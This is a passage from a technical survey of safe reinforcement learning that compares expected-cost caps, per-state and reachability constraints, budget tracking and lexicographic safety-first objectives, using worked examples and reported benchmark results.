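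Whether that is a fault depends on who has to meet the limit. An operator with thousands of machines and a legal ceiling of 0.125 on their combined frequency would want the machines at $y$ to compensate for those in chain 1, because the combined frequency would otherwise be 0.15. The owner of a single machine at $y$ gets nothing in return for the sacrifice.

### An unlikely branch can be reckless

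The residual cap can also be far too loose. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wins a lottery with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A winner can save the money or squander it, and a loser can buy a yacht or go without. The expected frequency of being broke is capped at 0.3. A loser who buys the yacht is broke with frequency 0.4, and losing is so likely that this would break the cap, so losers go without. The published formula implies that they are then broke with frequency 0.2.

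With $\varepsilon$ in place of $p$, the cap left for a winner is

$$d_y = \frac{0.3 - 0.2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} = 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the chance of winning is one in a thousand, this comes to 100.2, even though the frequency cannot exceed 1. A winner who squandered everything and stayed broke forever would raise the overall average only from 0.2 to 0.2008.

Chong and colleagues say squandering becomes optimal when $\varepsilon < 1/11$, because their adjustment to the constraint, $0.1(1 - 1/\varepsilon)$, reaches $-1$ at $\varepsilon = 1/11$. This bound is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The residual cap reaches 1 at $\varepsilon = 1/8$ and excludes nothing at or below that value. If squandering leads to a frequency $f$ above 0.3, the cap permits it whenever $\varepsilon \le 0.1/(f - 0.2)$. For $f = 0.5$, the cap permits squandering on a branch with a probability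 of up to one in three, so the branch doesn't have to be rare.

The example depends partly on the losers leaving some of their allowance unused. An agent that may randomise would also buy the yacht after some of its losses, until the average reached 0.3. It would then squander a win only if squandering brought more reward per unit of cost than the yacht did. The probability $\varepsilon$ does not affect that comparison, because it scales the reward and the cost equally. Even so, the cap does not limit the risk within any one branch, and a winner could still be broke all the time if the reward was high enough.

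### Limits on every path, or only on what the agent controls

Haviv's own remedy was a sample-path constraint, which requires a run to stay within the limit with probability one. A policy is then feasible at the start exactly when it is feasible at every state it can reach, so staying well under the limit in one branch cannot make up for exceeding it in another. Chong and colleagues apply this constraint to a second lottery, in which winners and losers both choose whether to buy a yacht. The result matches common sense, since winners buy one and losers, who cannot afford it, do not.

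In Haviv's own problem, however, the remedy leaves no feasible policy. Half of the runs enter chain 1, where the frequency is 0.2, and no action can bring them below 0.125. A one-off hazard causes the same problem, because any limit below 1 on every path means that the hazard may never occur, and no policy in the running example can guarantee that from either start. Sample-path constraints are better suited to costs that average out over a long run.

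*Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) lets a designer cap the probability of a pattern of events, for instance that one nuclear reactor fails while two others are still working. But the cap applies to the probability calculated from the start distribution and does not adjust to the path taken, so a policy can meet it on average and still be dangerous on some branches.

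Chong and colleagues prefer to constrain only what a decision can affect. In Haviv's problem, that means separate limits on chains 2 and 3 and none on chain 1. The agent at $y$ may then choose $b$, because 0.1 is below 0.125, and the same policy is optimal from $x$ and from $y$. However, the overall frequency is now 0.15, which is too high if the designer needed 0.125 overall. Someone must also work out in advance which dangers are unavoidable. If the agent could influence its chances of entering chain 1, leaving that chain unconstrained would remove any safety reason to stay out of it, and the designer would need a further limit on the earlier decision.

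### A hazard limit at every state

A designer can avoid sorting the controllable dangers from the rest by imposing the same limit in every state. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, requires expected cost to stay below the threshold from every state, regardless of where the episode began. What the agent may do then doesn't depend on what might have happened on another branch.

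The limit may be impossible to meet in some states, so the designer also needs a fallback. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) specifies the best-performing action whose hazard probability is within the limit or, if there is none, the least hazardous action. With a limit of 0.06, the agent in the running example takes the fast route from A, which has a hazard probability of 0.05, and the safe route from B, which exceeds the limit at 0.10 but is the least hazardous option there.

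If A and B are equally likely, the average hazard is 0.075 and the average reward is 7. An average cap of 0.06 would require the agent to take the safe route from B and let it take the fast route from A only a quarter of the time, which would lower the average reward to 4.75. A limit at every state can therefore allow more risk from some states than an average cap does. Here it allows more from A, because the hazard from A no longer has to be low enough to offset the hazard from B.

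Lee and colleagues want a policy that never randomises, so that people can explain its decisions. They show that an ordinary method for learning such a policy under this kind of limit may never settle. Their example has a state $s^1$ with a failure state on its left and a state $s^2$ on its right, and the goal is beyond $s^2$. At $s^1$ the agent chooses left or right, and moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and the opposite direction with probability 0.3. At $s^2$ it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and returns to $s^1$ with probability 0.7. Each step gives a reward of −1, so shorter episodes earn more reward, and going left ends the episode sooner. The limit on hazard is 0.85.

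Suppose that the current policy is to go right. The method estimates the hazard of going left by assuming that the agent goes left now and follows the current policy afterwards:

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.59 \approx 0.82,$$

where 0.59 is the hazard of always going right. This is within the limit, so the method switches to going left. But now the agent goes left on every visit to $s^1$, and the true hazard is $0.7/(1 - 0.3 \times 0.7) \approx 0.89$. That breaks the limit, so the method switches back to going right, whereupon left looks acceptable again at 0.82. The cycle has no end.

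Each estimate is correct for the policy it describes. An agent that went left on its first visit and right on all later ones would have a hazard of 0.82 from the start. But on its second visit it would face the same state and the same limit, so by the same reasoning it would go left again. Lee and colleagues don't allow randomisation, so the only policy that meets the limit is always to go right. With randomisation, the agent could go left about 82 per cent of the time and meet the limit exactly.

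Recursive constraints stop the cycle by giving the method a memory. In the simplest version, an action that fails the test once stays barred. In the example, left fails when its hazard is 0.89, so the method converges on right. But estimates made early in learning are often wrong, and one bad estimate could bar a good action permanently.

Lee and colleagues therefore test each action over increasingly long horizons. The chance of failure within one step depends only on the action, so the first test needs no policy. They use the result to set a first policy, then use that policy to estimate the chance of failure within two steps, and so on. An action has to pass at every horizon, so the set of permitted actions can only shrink. Because the set is finite, it eventually stops changing.

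One experiment compared recursive constraints with the ordinary method on a grid with a cliff, where the agent moved as intended with probability 0.5 and otherwise in a random direction. For a wide range of limits around 0.8, the ordinary method ended with policies that exceeded the limit, although it estimated that they were within it. With recursive constraints and a horizon of 15 steps, the policies converged and violated no constraints. The test was small and used known transition probabilities, and recursive constraints can make the agent more cautious than the limit requires.

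Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2019), in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*, address the same mismatch with a stricter test. They first compute how dangerous each action is if the agent follows a cautious baseline policy afterwards, then let a reward-seeking policy choose among the actions that pass. Because that policy repeatedly departs from the baseline, it can take on more risk at every step. To keep the chance of an accident over $T$ steps below $c$, their general guarantee sets the limit on each action's danger at $c/T$. For example, a cap of 0.01 over a hundred steps gives a limit of 0.0001 per action.

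A test this strict may rule out nearly everything worth doing, and Maeda and colleagues do not claim that their policies are optimal. But the danger estimates do not depend on reward, so the agent can reuse them for other tasks. In a driving simulation, an agent that had learned on one circuit completed a differently shaped one without an accident, whereas an agent trained with a fixed penalty crashed.

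### Reachability constraints

If a single violation would be a catastrophe, the natural limit at every state is zero. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument about collisions, for which safety on average is not enough. Reachability analysis, which comes from control engineering, identifies the states where a limit of zero is possible. Let $h(s)$ be positive in any state that violates a safety rule and zero or less elsewhere. For a system without randomness, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives the standard definition: the value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is its worst future violation,

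$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_t h(s_t),$$

and the largest feasible set contains every state from which some policy keeps this at or below zero. A car that is heading for a wall too fast to stop has not yet violated anything, but it is already outside the feasible set.

An earlier method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), maximises reward inside the feasible set and minimises the worst violation outside it. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) find two faults in RCRL. First, it assumes a deterministic environment. In a random one, almost every state may carry some risk under even the safest policy, so the feasible set may be nearly empty and excludes both A and B, for example.

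The second fault is that an agent that has already violated the constraint can have no incentive to recover. If every violation is equally bad, the maximum is the same for one violation as for a thousand. In a simple test in which the agent pushed a point along a line, a policy trained with RCRL never brought the point back into the feasible set, although it could have.

Ganai and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with $\phi^*(s)$, the hazard probability from state $s$ under a safest policy, and replace the worst violation with the total discounted cost. Their method, RESPO, then maximises

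$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - \phi^*(s))\,V_r^\pi(s) - \phi^*(s)\,V_c^\pi(s)\big],$$

where $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected reward and cost from the start. A further constraint asks for zero cost with probability $1 - \phi^*(s)$. Where the agent can be perfectly safe, it seeks reward subject to a cost of zero, and where violations are certain, it only tries to reduce them.

Experiments compared RESPO with seven other safe methods in six simulated environments, with five training runs each. In a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but committed over three times as many violations. Setting an ordinary CMDP threshold to zero was no substitute for RESPO, because a multiplier method trained that way committed few violations but earned almost no reward. Its multiplier on cost grew until the cost term far outweighed the reward.

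Later work keeps both kinds of signal. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, adjusts the multiplier using the cost of whole episodes and shapes the reward using a prediction of reachability.

### Carrying the remaining budget

A designer who has to accept some hazard needs a budget above zero that still depends on the agent's state or path. One way is to add the current constraint level, meaning the budget that remains, to the state. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) proves that, for a problem with finitely many random outcomes, this is enough to restore Bellman's principle. The optimal policy then remains optimal from every combination of state and level.

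In Haviv's example, "at $y$ with 0.05 left" and "at $y$ with 0.125 left" become two different states, so it is no longer odd that the agent chooses $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) tests a related device, a "risk-to-go", on the same example. Neither device is likely to persuade someone who shares Haviv's objection, because the level at $y$ is still 0.05 because of chain 1, even when that number is part of the state.

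The level also has to change as the episode proceeds. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) show in *Beyond Hard Constraints* why the obvious rule, subtracting each cost as it arises, fails when chance is involved. Suppose that a trip starts at a depot and leads to A or B with equal probability, and that the threshold is 0.06 with no discounting. No cost has arisen by the time the agent reaches A or B, so the remaining budget is still 0.06. That permits the fast route from A but no route from B, where even the safe route has a hazard of 0.10. If the agent takes the fast route from A and the safe route from B anyway, the overall hazard is 0.075, which exceeds the threshold.

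Brahmanage and Kumar propose what they call soft budget-tracking. Let $V_C^*(s)$ be the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and let $Q_C^*(s,a)$ be the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first. An agent with budget $\delta$ may take only actions with $Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta$. When it arrives in the next state $s'$, its budget becomes

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

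The first term covers the unavoidable cost of the new state. The second is the slack, the amount by which the old budget exceeded the minimum. The agent therefore always has at least one permitted action, however unlucky it has been. If the threshold is at least as high as the minimal expected cost from the start distribution, any policy that keeps to permitted actions meets the original cap.

The minimal hazard from the depot is 0.055, so the slack is 0.005. The budget becomes 0.015 at A and 0.105 at B. Only the safe routes fit these budgets, so the overall hazard is 0.055. This is safe but wasteful, because the average reward is 4, while the best policy under the average cap earns 4.75 by using all the slack at A, where it adds more reward. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their rule can be stricter than the original constraint. On a grid world for which they could compute the best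 policy exactly, their policy matched it when moves were reliable and earned slightly less reward when they were not.

They then tested BCRL on 38 simulated tasks from a standard benchmark, comparing it with four methods that can also work with different budgets. The agents learned only from recorded data. BCRL first learns the lowest achievable cost, ignoring reward, and then learns to earn reward using only permitted actions, so it has no multiplier to adjust. Each result combines three training runs with three thresholds, evaluated over 20 episodes. In the table, a cost above 1 means the average exceeded the threshold.

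| Method | Safety Gym, 21 tasks: reward / cost | BulletGym, 8 tasks: reward / cost | MetaDrive, 9 tasks: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

In each family of tasks, BCRL earned the most reward of the methods whose average cost was within the threshold. Its lead over CAPS was tiny in the first two families and large in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Results varied a good deal around the averages. On one button-pressing task, BCRL's cost was 0.79 with a spread of 2.10, so some results must have been well over the threshold. The guarantee assumes exact knowledge of the minimal costs, but here the agent had to estimate them from data.

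Brahmanage and Kumar also trained the agents on historical ship movements in the Singapore Strait. BCRL succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and its rate of close encounters with other vessels was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the recorded ships. CAPS had a lower encounter rate, 0.23, but succeeded only 73 per cent of the time. CCAC had the lowest rate, 0.11, but never completed the task.

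## The case for ranking safety first

Every limit described so far requires someone to choose a number. A designer may instead want the agent to be as safe as possible, and to earn as much reward as it can without giving up any of that safety. This aim needs no number, because it ranks policies instead of limiting them.

The ranking works like the order of words in a dictionary, which compares first letters and looks at the second letters only if the first ones match. Mathematicians call such an order lexicographic. If policy $\pi$ has hazard probability $h(\pi)$, then

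$$\pi \text{ is better than } \pi' \iff h(\pi) < h(\pi'),\ \text{ or } h(\pi) = h(\pi') \text{ and } J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi').$$

At A, a safety-first ranking places the safe route (hazard 0.01, reward 4) above the fast one (hazard 0.05, reward 10), and would do so even if the fast route's reward were a million. A ranking can also have more than two levels. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must first avoid collisions, then obey traffic rules, and only then save fuel or keep passengers comfortable.

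### The axioms behind a single reward

Shakerinava and colleagues derive this ranking from axioms about preference. They begin with the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility. These axioms concern lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A policy is a lottery because it gives each possible episode a probability.

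- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the designer finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

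Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a designer's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be given a numerical utility such that the designer prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

A cap on expected cost breaks Independence, as Haviv's example shows. Under his cap of 0.125, chain 3 is better than chain 2 because both are feasible and chain 3 has a higher reward. Mixing each half and half with chain 1 reverses the order, because the mixture with chain 3 exceeds the cap. This reversal violates Independence because both mixtures contain the same share of chain 1. Shakerinava and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that CMDPs violate both Independence and Continuity, and they attribute the unusual behaviour of optimal policies in CMDPs to these violations.

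The continuity axiom implies that safety can be traded against reward at a finite rate. Suppose that a delivery can earn 10 or 4, or end in a collision. Continuity requires that some gamble between earning 10 and a collision be exactly as good as a certain 4. If the designer is indifferent when the chance of a collision is 0.01, then the utility of a collision must be −590, because $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 590 = 4$. A designer who puts safety first violates continuity because no chance of a collision makes them indifferent. They prefer the certain 4 whenever the gamble carries any chance of a collision, and prefer the 10 only when that chance is zero.

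Hausner showed in 1954 that if a designer's preferences satisfy the other three axioms, but not necessarily Continuity, the designer still maximises expected utility, but the utility of an outcome is an ordered list of numbers. The designer takes the expected value of each entry and compares the resulting lists lexicographically. Ordinary utility is the case in which the list has one entry.

As with a single utility, we can rescale each entry in these lists without changing the ranking, but we can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For example, the pairs $(-h, R)$ and $(-h, R - 1000h)$ rank all lotteries identically, because the second entry matters only when two hazards are equal, and then the extra term subtracts the same amount from both lotteries. But adding reward to the safety entry would change the ranking.

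### Safety First

Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues reduce it to two with an axiom that they call Safety First. It singles out an unsafe outcome $o^\dagger$ and requires that, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \;\prec\; q,$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". A one-in-a-billion chance of $o^\dagger$ therefore makes any lottery worse than the poorest of the safe ones. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, so the designer can trade one safe reward against another as usual.

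The axiom compares a risky lottery with a perfectly safe one, but Independence extends it to two risky ones. If the hazards are 0.01 and 0.05, both lotteries contain at least a 0.01 chance of $o^\dagger$, and we can cancel this shared part by Independence. This leaves a perfectly safe lottery and one with some hazard, so Safety First applies. If the hazards are equal, cancelling them leaves two safe lotteries, which we rank by reward.

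The utility of a safe outcome is then $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility, and the utility of an unsafe outcome is $(-1, 0)$. A lottery that is safe with probability $\alpha$, and whose safe outcomes have an average utility of $u'$, has the utility

$$(\alpha - 1,\; \alpha u').$$

The safety entry is the hazard probability with a minus sign. The reward entry is the expected reward when every run that ends in the hazard counts as zero. (For the running example, assume from here on that such episodes earn nothing, so that the rewards in the table are already of this kind.)

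To apply this to decisions over time, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of Memorylessness. An event that has already happened must either leave the designer's preferences about the future unchanged or end the episode, so that nothing later matters. Write $e$ for the first event in an episode and $\tau$ for the rest of it. Unless $e$ ends the episode, the utility of the whole is

$$u_1(e\cdot\tau) = u_1(\tau), \qquad u_2(e\cdot\tau) = \big(1 + u_1(\tau)\big)\, r(e) + \gamma(e)\, u_2(\tau).$$

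The first equation carries the safety entry back unchanged. In the second, $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the episode stays safe, so a reward now counts only to the extent that the agent is likely to stay safe later.

Suppose a robot earns 5 for collecting a parcel, then crosses a road with a hazard probability of 0.1, and earns 3 on the other side. With no discount, the utility from the road onward is $(-0.1, 2.7)$, and the utility of the whole trip is $(-0.1,\; 0.9 \times 5 + 2.7) = (-0.1, 7.2)$. A CMDP would normally count the 5 even if the robot crashes afterwards, for an expected reward of 7.7. The two calculations can therefore rank two equally dangerous policies differently if one policy earns more of its reward before the danger.

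### One policy for every start

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy that never randomises is optimal from every start state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such a policy also exists under a lexicographic objective. In a CMDP, however, the agent may have to randomise, and the best policy may depend on the start state.

Their proof handles the entries in order. The safety entry alone defines an ordinary MDP, whose optimal policies are exactly those that take only the safest actions in each state. The proof then removes all other actions, so every remaining policy has the same safety entry. The reward entry defines a second ordinary MDP on the remaining actions, which has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every start state.

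As the preprint stands, however, the theorem about optimal policies does not cover the Safety First utility that motivates it. The theorem assumes that the multipliers applied to future utility, which act as discount factors, are all below 1. The recursion above multiplies the future safety entry by exactly 1, and its proof shows that no other value works. All runs that end in the hazard are equally bad by definition, so an earlier event cannot make the hazard count for less. The abstract of the version by Shakerinava and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 repeats that optimal policies keep many desirable properties of ordinary MDPs, and does not mention multipliers.

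Discounting safety would satisfy the condition but change the aim. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain disaster at step 500 counts for less than a 2 per cent chance of one at step 1. An agent that ranks safety first would therefore choose the certain disaster, whatever the rewards. Discounting would also break ties between equally hazardous routes. If two routes each carry a hazard of 0.01, one at step 10 and the other at step 11, the agent would always take the route with the later hazard, even if the earlier one earned far more.

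### Two passes

An earlier paper, *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), covers the undiscounted case. Its method first maximises the probability of staying safe for ever, then the long-run average reward per step on the runs that stay safe. When the transition probabilities are known, the computation takes two passes.

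The first pass finds the minimal hazard $h^*(s)$ from every state. One way is to start with an estimate of 1 in every bad state and 0 everywhere else, and then to update every other state repeatedly with

$$h(s) \leftarrow \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s').$$

After $n$ updates, $h(s)$ is the lowest achievable chance of entering a bad state within $n$ steps, and it rises towards $h^*(s)$ as $n$ grows. The agent then keeps only the actions that attain the minimum:

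$$A^*(s) = \Big\{a : \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h^*(s') = h^*(s)\Big\}.$$

The second pass maximises reward using only these actions. To average over safe runs alone, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues rescale the transition probabilities to

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{1 - h^*(s')}{1 - h^*(s)}.$$

Suppose a kept action leads with equal probability to a state with a minimal hazard of 0 or to one with a minimal hazard of 0.2. The minimal hazard before the move is then 0.1, and the rescaled probabilities are $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$. These are the expected frequencies of the two moves among runs that stay safe. Both passes take polynomial time, and existing probabilistic model checkers can run them.

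This procedure is correct only if the kept actions produce the safest policies and no others, which Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove. From some states the agent can stay safe for ever with certainty, and the kept actions never lead out of them. From every other state that is not yet bad, any policy has some chance of reaching a bad state within a fixed number of steps, so a run eventually reaches either a permanently safe state, where $h^*$ is 0, or a bad state, where $h^*$ is 1. Kept actions leave the expected value of $h^*$ unchanged at every step, so however the agent combines them, the probability of ending in a bad state equals the value of $h^*$ at the start.

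This also repairs the theorem about uniformly optimal policies. Its proof needs safety to be discounted only to show that the safest policies are those built from the safest actions, and Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show the same without discounting. If reward is still discounted, the rest of the proof still holds, and one policy that never randomises is optimal from every start state.

In the running example, the agent makes one decision from each start, so the first pass just compares the routes. It keeps only the safe route at A and at B, which leaves no choice for the second pass. The agent doesn't need a threshold or the probability of each start. We can now add a third route from A, with a hazard of 0.01 and a reward of 6.

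| Start | Route | Hazard probability | Expected reward | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0.01 | 4 | keeps | rejects |
| A | third | 0.01 | 6 | keeps | selects |
| A | fast | 0.05 | 10 | removes | |
| B | safe | 0.10 | 4 | keeps | selects |
| B | fast | 0.20 | 10 | removes | |

Reward now rises from 4 to 6 at A, with no loss of safety. If the third route's hazard had been 0.0101, the first pass would have removed it. Critics of the ranking object to this kind of rigidity.

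Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with a four-step planning problem on a coloured map, where leaving certain states carries a 0.1 chance of becoming unsafe. From one state the agent turns away from high rewards because the other direction is safer, but from another, where both directions are equally safe, it moves towards them.

### Why the same method can fail for a goal

Many tasks seem to need a different top priority, such as reaching a destination with the highest possible probability, and pruning is less reliable for them. Suppose that in some state the agent can either go, which takes it to the goal, or wait, which leaves it where it is. Waiting once does not reduce the best achievable chance of arrival, so the first pass keeps both actions, but an agent that always waits never arrives. A policy made up of kept actions may therefore not be optimal, even though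 each action belongs to some optimal policy. Waiting for ever is not a problem if the aim is only to avoid danger, because a run that never leaves a safe state is safe.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues solve the problem for one second objective, the expected number of steps to the goal on runs that reach it. Waiting forever then counts as infinitely many steps, so the second pass rejects it. They test this on a game in which a robot crosses a frozen lake full of holes and sometimes slips sideways. In one layout, a standard tool found a strategy with the highest possible chance of arrival, but it took 345 steps on average. The two-pass method found a strategy with the same chance of arrival that took 34.

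They then generated 100 random layouts on a 10-by-10 grid. The standard tool's strategy took at least twice as long as the two-pass strategy in nine out of ten layouts, at least ten times as long in 69 per cent, and at least a thousand times as long in 23 per cent. The tool's strategies were still correct, because speed was not part of the objective it was given. When many policies tie on the first level of a ranking, the second level can make a large difference.

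With other second objectives, there may be no best policy. Suppose waiting earns 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, and going to the goal earns nothing. An agent that waits $n$ times and then goes is certain to arrive, and its discounted reward is $10(1 - 0.9^n)$. Waiting once more always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal. Without the condition on multipliers in the theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues, a lexicographic objective may therefore have no optimal policy. A designer can avoid this problem by defining safety as staying out of bad states, or by setting a deadline and making the time left part of the state.

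### A cap at the minimal hazard

From any single start, a cap can reproduce the ranking exactly. If the cap $d$ equals $h^*(s_0)$, the minimal hazard from start $s_0$, only the safest policies from $s_0$ are feasible. The CMDP then picks the one with the highest reward, as the second pass does, so the two have the same optimum from $s_0$ as long as they count reward in the same way.

At A, a cap of 0.01 rules out even occasional use of the fast route, so the agent takes the third route for a reward of 6. With a cap of 0.011, it can take the fast route 2.5 per cent of the time and raise the reward to 6.1. With a cap of 0.009, no policy is feasible. To reproduce the ranking with a cap, the designer has to know the minimal hazard exactly, and estimating it is a separate problem. For a start distribution, a cap reproduces the ranking if it equals the average minimal hazard, which is 0.055 when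 A and B are equally likely. No start can then exceed its minimum hazard, because no other start can fall below its own minimum to compensate.

A policy can meet such a cap but cannot stay strictly below it, so some methods for CMDPs lose their guarantees. The results of Ding and colleagues on multipliers, for instance, require a policy that stays strictly below the threshold.

A large penalty can sometimes lead to the same choices as the ranking. With the third route available, the fast route from A is worth taking only if the penalty per unit of hazard is below $4/0.04 = 100$, and the fast route from B only if it is below $6/0.10 = 60$. Any penalty above 100 therefore makes the agent choose as it would under the ranking from both starts, including taking the third route over the safe one. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and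 fixed. But if the fast route's reward rose much higher, the designer would have to raise the penalty. The ranking would need no adjustment, because the designer can state it before knowing anything about the routes.

### Learning a ranked objective

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn both levels of the ranking from experience. Research on this goes back to a 1998 paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, the last of whom later wrote the blog post on CMDPs. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to modern algorithms and proved that these converge. They recommend the approach when a designer wants a policy to be as safe as possible but does not know in advance what level of safety is achievable. They promise safety only for the final policy, not during learning.

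One family of their algorithms learns to estimate each action's future safety and future reward. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose estimated safety is within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best and picks the one with the highest estimated reward, apart from occasional random actions to explore. The tolerance is necessary because estimates are never exactly equal, even for equally safe actions. At A, an agent might estimate the hazard of the safe route at 0.0099 and that of the third route at 0.0102. Without a tolerance, it would take the safe route because of estimation error alone. With a tolerance of 0.005, it keeps both routes and still removes the fast one.

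The proof of convergence requires $\tau$ to be smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions in the same state. Read literally, this rules out exact ties, which are the only cases in which the lower level of the ranking affects the choice, so the condition presumably refers to nonzero gaps. Even then, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the designer cannot generally know the smallest gap in advance. They therefore prove, for any tolerance, the weaker guarantee that in the long run the agent falls short of the best achievable safety by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 allows a shortfall of up to 0.1. The bound grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so it provides no guarantee for an undiscounted hazard.

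The other family adjusts the policy directly. It first improves safety until progress stops and records the level reached. It then improves reward, more slowly, while a Lagrange multiplier keeps safety from falling more than $\tau$ below that level. This amounts to solving a CMDP in which the algorithm finds the threshold itself. The multiplier method needs the tolerance $\tau$, which shrinks towards zero as learning goes on.

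Skalse and colleagues compared one algorithm from the first family (LDQN) and two from the second (LA2C and LPPO) with three methods for constrained learning, running each ten times in three simulated environments. The results were mixed:

- In a cart-and-pole task with a safe zone, nearly all the methods learned fairly safe policies. LDQN earned the most reward of these, while LA2C and LPPO cut cost further and earned less.
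- On a grid with unsafe squares, LDQN was the safest but earned no reward at all. LA2C and LPPO matched the safety of two of the constrained methods and earned more than either.
- At a busy road junction, every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random. LA2C and a constrained method, RCPO, earned the most reward among the safety-minded methods.

Skalse and colleagues see the junction result as a graceful failure, since the agents at least learned to reach their destination. A designer who cares about collisions may disagree. The ranking requires only the best safety available, so an agent that has failed to learn any safety goes on to pursue reward, just as it would if no safer policy existed. With a cap, the same collision rate would at least have shown up as a missed target.

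Later work has tried to remove the dependence on tolerances. Qiu, Wang and colleagues argue in *LPPG-RL* (2026) that the earlier methods for continuous actions require thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. This is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' claim, because a designer can know the scale of a reward without knowing what level of safety is achievable. LPPG-RL works with gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy most improves each objective. It accepts an update $d$ only if $g \cdot d \ge 0$ for the gradient $g$ of every higher-ranked objective. Suppose the gradient for safety is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient for reward is $(-1, 1)$. Following the reward gradient would reduce safety, so the method projects it onto the nearest direction that does not, $(0, 1)$. LPPG-RL outperformed two earlier lexicographic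 methods, but only in variants of a simple navigation task.

In *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first algorithm for ranked objectives with proven regret bounds. These bounds limit how much the agent loses while learning compared with the best possible strategy. The result applies to environments whose transitions and rewards have a linear structure.

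Some recent methods train an agent for safety first but do not rank safety above reward. Yang and colleagues train an agent on recorded data, first to reduce cost and then to earn reward. They report fewer violations and better performance than constrained methods on a standard set of tasks, and they prove bounds on how much data the agent needs. But their final objective is to maximise reward among policies whose expected cost is within a budget, which a multiplier enforces in the reward phase. With a budget of 0.06, an agent at A would take the fast route, which it would reject if safety were ranked first.

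*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) also starts by training a policy for the highest probability of reaching a target safely, then relaxes it towards a chosen level of safety. In one environment, the agent never learned to use a narrow gap that would have lowered its costs. The likely reason, according to the paper, is the order of training. An agent that starts from the safest policy may settle on a cautious one nearby, even when the designer is willing to accept more risk.

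## What must be known before a threshold can be set

A designer who caps hazard must choose an acceptable level, usually before training the agent, while one who ranks safety first doesn't have to. Ganai and colleagues count this among the main difficulties of CMDPs, because the threshold often needs a lot of tuning, which relies on prior knowledge of the environment. Defenders of the cap can reply that a threshold should express what people will accept, which people can decide without knowing what the agent can achieve. The two sides disagree largely about how often an acceptable threshold is also workable.

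### The usable range

Suppose that every episode begins in the same state $s$. Let $h^*(s)$ be the minimal hazard from $s$, and let $h_r(s)$ be the hazard of the policy that earns the most reward when nothing limits the hazard (or of the safest such policy, if several tie). No policy can meet a threshold below $h^*(s)$. If the threshold is $h_r(s)$ or higher, the reward-maximising policy already meets it and the cap does nothing. A threshold $d$ is therefore both feasible and binding only if

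$$h^*(s) \le d < h_r(s).$$

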